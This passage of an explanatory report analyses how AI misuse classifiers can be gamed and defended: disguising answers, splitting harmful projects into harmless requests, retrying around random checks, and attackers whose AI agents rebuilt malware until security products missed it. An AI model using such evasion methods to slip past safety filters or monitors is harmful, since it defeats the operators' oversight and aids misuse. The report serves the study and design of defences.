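| Answer | Style and format | The useful content |
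| Account history | The account, if new ones are cheap | A verified identity or a long record |

Answer filters have an advantage over prompt filters because changing an answer to evade them tends to make it less useful. The same reasoning supports judging an agent's command without its explanation, as Anthropic does in auto mode.

The advantage depends on how much a disguise damages the answer. Suppose an answer is worth 10 units to a user, and getting it in disguised form takes 4 units of effort. If the disguise destroys 70% of the answer's value, the user gets only 3 units, so the effort isn't worthwhile. If it destroys 10%, the user gets 9 units, and the effort is worthwhile. In the tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, disguises removed anywhere from almost none to most of the model's advantage over guessing. Better models may therefore weaken this protection, and the intractability theorems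 show that some disguised harms could be impossible for any practical filter to catch.

When a user splits a harmful project into harmless requests, judging the answers doesn't help if each answer is harmless too. A prompt classifier that reads months of the account's history could then do better than an exchange classifier that reads only the current conversation, because it has broader evidence.

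Waiting also helps because users can't adapt a finished conversation to a classifier that doesn't exist yet. In the game, the operator commits to a classifier and users respond, but a later review reverses that order. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search old contractor conversations for biological misuse, and nobody could reword those conversations to evade the newer model. Such a review can lead to a ban or a better filter, but it can't take back an answer, so it works best alongside an early check, particularly for projects that take weeks.

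### Defenses and their costs

Keeping a classifier secret makes it harder to game, but Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because details can leak and outsiders can learn from the verdicts. An operator could also hide the verdicts, for example by giving flagged users a weaker answer without telling them. Harmless users would then have no reason to rephrase or appeal, and might rely on the weaker answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic promised, after a public backlash, to tell people when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns.

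Random checks reduce the expected gain from gaming. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) covers classifiers that accept an input with a certain probability. In the earlier example with a cutoff of 6, suppose the operator also gives a random half of the accepted requests a thorough, error-free check. The expected gain from disguising a dangerous request falls from 2 to 1, so users have reason to gain at most about 2 points. The share of all requests that are dangerous and get through falls from 40% to 10%, but the operator has to check 30% of all requests thoroughly.

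Choosing requests at random for a thorough check works only if something deters users from retrying. If each attempt had a separate 50% chance of being checked, a user who tried three times would have an 87.5% chance of avoiding the check at least once. The operator could prevent this by making the random choice once per account and keeping the result. A penalty also helps, but if the operator checks only 10% of requests, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain from succeeding.

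Retraining closes known gaps, but each round takes new labels and testing, and may change which harmless requests the filter blocks. AI is also making it easier for attackers to respond. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to Russian espionage, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. This is direct evidence of attackers adapting to detectors, though these detectors looked for malware rather than dangerous requests, and the report gives no success rate.

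Verified identity makes accounts harder to replace and gives users something to lose. It can also reduce false alarms about professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of trusted access to support defensive security work, along with stronger safeguards for all users. But verification reduces privacy and excludes people who can't or won't prove who they are. Identity can also be misleading when someone else uses the account. Anthropic found that one attacker had used a stolen API key, the code that gives a customer's software access to a model, for about three weeks. An account score would have attributed that activity to the victim.

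Mistakes also do more harm when the penalty applies to a whole account. Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. For the second half, the campaign site No AI Lockout quotes company figures of 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans. The overturned bans equal about 3.3% of appeals, but the number of wrong bans is unknown because most banned users never appealed and the reviewers may have missed some mistakes.

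Operators can also reduce what users gain from misrepresenting themselves. OpenAI's safe-completion training partly does this by focusing on the content of the answer. If a model gives everyone the same general overview of a dangerous subject, a user gains nothing by falsely claiming to be a teacher. But specialists who need more detail won't get it unless the company has another way to verify who they are.
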